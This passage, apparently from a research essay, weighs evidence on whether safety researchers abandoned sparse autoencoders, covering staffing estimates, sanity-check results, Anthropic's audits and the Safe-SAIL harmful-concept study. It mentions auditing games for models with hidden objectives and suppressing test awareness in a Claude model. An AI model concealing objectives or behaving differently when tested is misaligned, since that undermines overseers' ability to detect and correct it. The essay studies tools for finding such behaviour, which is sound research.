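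At face value, these ranges are evidence against the claim that fewer people work on SAEs. However, they are consistent with anything from no growth (50 both times) to a tenfold increase (10 to 100). The reviewers used only public information and said they were not specialists in most of the areas. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. A reader also reported that a language model seemed to have invented some titles in an unrelated section of the 2025 edition.

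The estimate also can't show whether people left SAE research during 2025. The 2025 edition mostly covers the year to 30 November 2025, which includes almost four months before DeepMind's announcement. Papers take months to appear, so some of the listed work probably reflects decisions made in 2024. The estimate doesn't cover 2026, and it combines people who improve SAEs with people who use or criticise them.

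Counting papers does not settle whether safety researchers cooled on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The 2025 entry has more than 40 outputs and the 2024 entry had 17, but the reviewers searched more systematically in 2025. Some of the outputs are criticisms, so a longer list can include more evidence against the method. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose, appears both as an output and as a critique, and the list also includes the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Other outputs continue work on design, such as a binary version of sparse coding and SAEs specialised for rare concepts.

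### What share of interpretability?

Sparse coding had the longest list of outputs of any interpretability agenda in the 2025 edition, with roughly a fifth of the total, so it is hard to argue that SAEs had become marginal by then. Their share may still have fallen since the 2024 edition, but that edition listed only selected outputs, so the shares can't be compared.

The staffing figures are also inconclusive. In 2024 the reviewers put general interpretability at "100+", but that was a catch-all entry that overlapped with sparse coding. The *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time equivalents. That agenda applies lightweight tools such as probes and steering to specific safety problems, much as DeepMind's team recommends. The estimate for sparse coding is higher, but the ranges overlap between 50 and 60, so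 pragmatic interpretability could have been slightly larger.

The two groups also overlap. One of the three outputs listed under pragmatic interpretability is Anthropic's auditing game with a hidden objective, in which the best team used an SAE. A researcher who stops designing SAEs and starts using them in audits might move from one entry to the other. That move would look like cooling in the staffing figures even if the researcher used SAEs every day.

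The names listed under each area suggest that DeepMind's researchers moved on from sparse coding while others continued, though they are only examples of the people working there. Nanda, Marks and Sharkey were listed under sparse coding in 2024 and under pragmatic interpretability in 2025. Only Leo Gao was on the sparse coding list in both years. The new names on that list included Lindsey and Ameisen of Anthropic, Dan Mossing of OpenAI, and Thomas Heap, whose work agarriga had cited as a reason for doubt.

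DeepMind's decision can look like the decision of a whole field because its team was unusually influential. agarriga attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and to the many young researchers he mentored, and Nanda wrote or co-wrote 12 of the outputs on the 2025 sparse coding list. When he changed his mind, the people who had followed him into the subject had reason to reconsider. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI followed DeepMind that year, and both published some of their most detailed safety work with SAEs after March.

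### The hope for a complete decomposition

The evidence that safety researchers cooled on SAEs is strongest where the goal is to reverse-engineer whole networks. DeepMind's team gave up that goal, and even Gao's defence of it relied more on models trained to be interpretable than on SAEs.

New results give further reason to doubt that SAEs find a model's true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data from known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. In further tests, random baselines were competitive with trained SAEs. A language model's features may not resemble the synthetic ones, so the 9% figure can't be applied directly to Claude or Gemma. But the synthetic test does show that an SAE can reconstruct data sparsely without recovering the features that produced it.

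Potts raises the more general problem that even a perfect reconstruction would not show which features are the true ones. Suppose an SAE represents a concept with one latent at strength 6. It could instead use two latents with the same direction, each at strength 3. Both give the same reconstruction and the same L1 penalty of 6λ, so the training loss is the same. TopK would favour the single latent, but then the answer depends on which sparsity method the researchers chose.

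Some people still want to make the original plan work. agarriga thinks that SAEs are the best attempt so far to find a model's concepts, and that finding them is the only way to fully understand how language models think. agarriga estimates that current SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in activations, and suggests trying many engineering improvements, such as using earlier tokens to help choose the active latents. agarriga is also open to a different theory of how models store concepts.

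Others are pursuing the same goal with a different method. Members of Sharkey's group now work at Goodfire on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into mechanisms that must add up to the original weights. They hope this will be more faithful to the model's own computation than an SAE. It can also treat a mechanism that spans several layers as one object. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* still includes SAEs and transcoders among current methods, alongside other approaches that promise alternative ways of understanding models.

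The UK AI Security Institute treats the defects of SAEs as research problems. Its agenda for outside researchers, *Interpretability*, asks for more efficient ways to train SAEs and warns that the sparsity objective can leave "holes" in what a latent detects. It also asks whether sparse methods would work on models that have concepts people don't, or that do most of their reasoning without writing text, where the tokens on which a latent fires would reveal much less. The institute still wants research on SAEs but does not assume that they will give a complete account of a model.

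### Use as a tool

In *Position* (2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones, much as DeepMind's team did. For example, an SAE might reveal an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, or one that predicts a health outcome. The paper surveys positive results from discovery and argues that failures with known concepts should not discourage people from trying it.

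This distinction explains many of the results, including why SAEs are useful for finding flaws in datasets, but not the result in *AuditBench*. The task there was discovery, yet the SAE tool helped very little, although the conditions did not suit the tool well.

Potts also doubts the discovery argument because an SAE has a fixed number of latents. When a concept does not appear among them, researchers can't tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it. This matters less to someone who only wants a few good leads.

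The other reason is cost. The first Gemma Scope used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Potts converts this into about 175,000 hours on a modern AI chip, or $210,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices, excluding the cost of producing and storing the activations. He argues that a researcher could train thousands or even millions of small supervised models for the price of one large SAE. But those models can't find unknown concepts, and many researchers can share one public SAE.

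Anthropic's interpretability team judged SAEs much more favourably in June 2026, the same month as Potts's song. Der and colleagues wrote that SAEs had "become a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" in Anthropic's models. The team typically finds a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and looks for important latents in it. It can then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts, or build an attribution graph to investigate the behaviour further. A person or another model has therefore usually noticed something in the text before the team uses the SAE.

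The UK institute also still uses SAEs, but as one option among several. Its job advert for the Model Transparency team, UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), mentions activation oracles, SAEs or probes as ways to detect misalignment that behavioural tests miss, though an advert is weak evidence of a team's daily work. Joseph Bloom, who leads the team, is an author of several papers on SAEs. But the team may prefer simpler methods. Black, one of its researchers, introduced a tool for running interpretability methods quickly on large models, and the announcement names probes, steering and activation oracles but not SAEs.

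Goodfire has a commercial reason to keep using the method. Contrary Research, an investor's research publication, reports that in December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a product built on SAEs trained on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. Customers can use the SAEs' latents to steer a model or classify text.

In December 2025, OpenAI was still publishing work that used SAEs, and DeepMind's team still recommended them for discovery. This doesn't support the claim that researchers stopped using SAEs. However, activation oracles can now do some of the same tasks, so the big labs may use SAEs for less of each investigation than they otherwise would.

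### Safe-SAIL

Researchers outside the American and British labs also kept working on SAEs for safety. The most detailed example is *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a project by Alibaba and several universities. It studied how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct represents pornography, politics, violence and terror. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a major language-processing conference, in July 2026.

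The team wanted an SAE with many distinct latents for these subjects, but describing every latent in every candidate SAE would have cost too much. It therefore looked for a cheap test that could identify the best SAE first. The researchers prepared 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a harmful concept, and a language model had rewritten the other to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. For each latent, they calculated:

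frequency = (pairs where the latent fires only on the original query) / (all pairs for that subject)

If a latent fires on the violent query but not on its rewritten partner in 30 of 100 pairs, its frequency is 0.30. The researchers counted the latents with a frequency above 0.25 and calculated the average frequency over the whole SAE.

They compared SAEs with different numbers of active latents, *k*, on the MLP output of layer 17. Each SAE had 20,480 latents. The last column gives the average correlation between a latent's real activations and the activations a language model predicted from its description.

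| *k* | Reconstruction error | Latents above 0.25 | Safety features found | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | none |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no usable safety features. This supports DeepMind's view that researchers had relied too heavily on reconstruction as a measure of progress. The lightweight test picked the right SAE, *k* = 200, but partly because the team also used pairs of this kind to filter the latents it later described.

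The team used automatic interpretation to describe the latents. To check each description, it had a model predict which segments of a text would activate the latent, rather than a value for every token. This cut the cost by 55%. The team released the final database of 1,758 safety-related features, along with the SAEs and a tool for exploring them.

*Safe-SAIL* is good evidence that people were still building SAE tools for safety in 2026. It is weaker evidence for SAEs as a method of discovery, since the researchers chose the four subjects in advance and trained the SAEs on text about them. Potts similarly complains that SAE research in general introduces supervision indirectly through the choice of training data. The descriptions are also rough, and even the best, written by DeepSeek-R1, had an average correlation of only about 0.33. The work concerns harmful content more than deception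 or hidden objectives, the problems that had drawn many safety researchers to SAEs.

### Sunk investment and selective reporting

A sceptic could reply that continued use shows only that people have already put work into SAEs. Anthropic has years of expertise and software built around them, and Goodfire has a product. Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs for discovery, also develop methods based on them. Once a team has a trained dictionary, trying it takes little effort, so using it does not show that the team would consider another worth training.

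This explanation fits work with public dictionaries better than it fits Anthropic's audits. An SAE trained on one Claude model does not automatically work on the next, and Anthropic trained new ones for several models after March 2025, so it was choosing to take on new costs. It was also willing to drop SAEs when a simpler method was enough, as when it used only contrasting prompts to suppress test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Habit and expertise may still have made SAEs a more natural choice for Anthropic than for a team starting from nothing.

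Researchers sometimes criticize a method they have invested in. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has several authors who had earlier used SAEs to interpret reasoning in language models, and DeepMind's team announced its negative results after building Gemma Scope.

Selective reporting is the more serious worry. Anthropic's system cards describe cases in which an SAE helped to explain a model's behaviour, but not how often researchers looked through the latents and learned nothing. A card describing five successes would read the same whether they came from 10 investigations or 500. The comparisons that include failures, such as *AuditBench* and the CHIVE experiment on unplanted behaviour, have mostly been unfavourable to SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic helped to produce some of these comparisons, so the company's staff have published unfavourable results too.

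Both objections concern whether SAEs are worth using, and cast little doubt on whether people still use them. To find out whether they are worthwhile, a lab could record every audit in which its researchers tried an SAE, including those where this turned up nothing, along with the time spent and whether a method that needs fewer resources reached the same answer. Anthropic is in the best position to do this because it has used SAEs in so many audits, but it has not published such a record.
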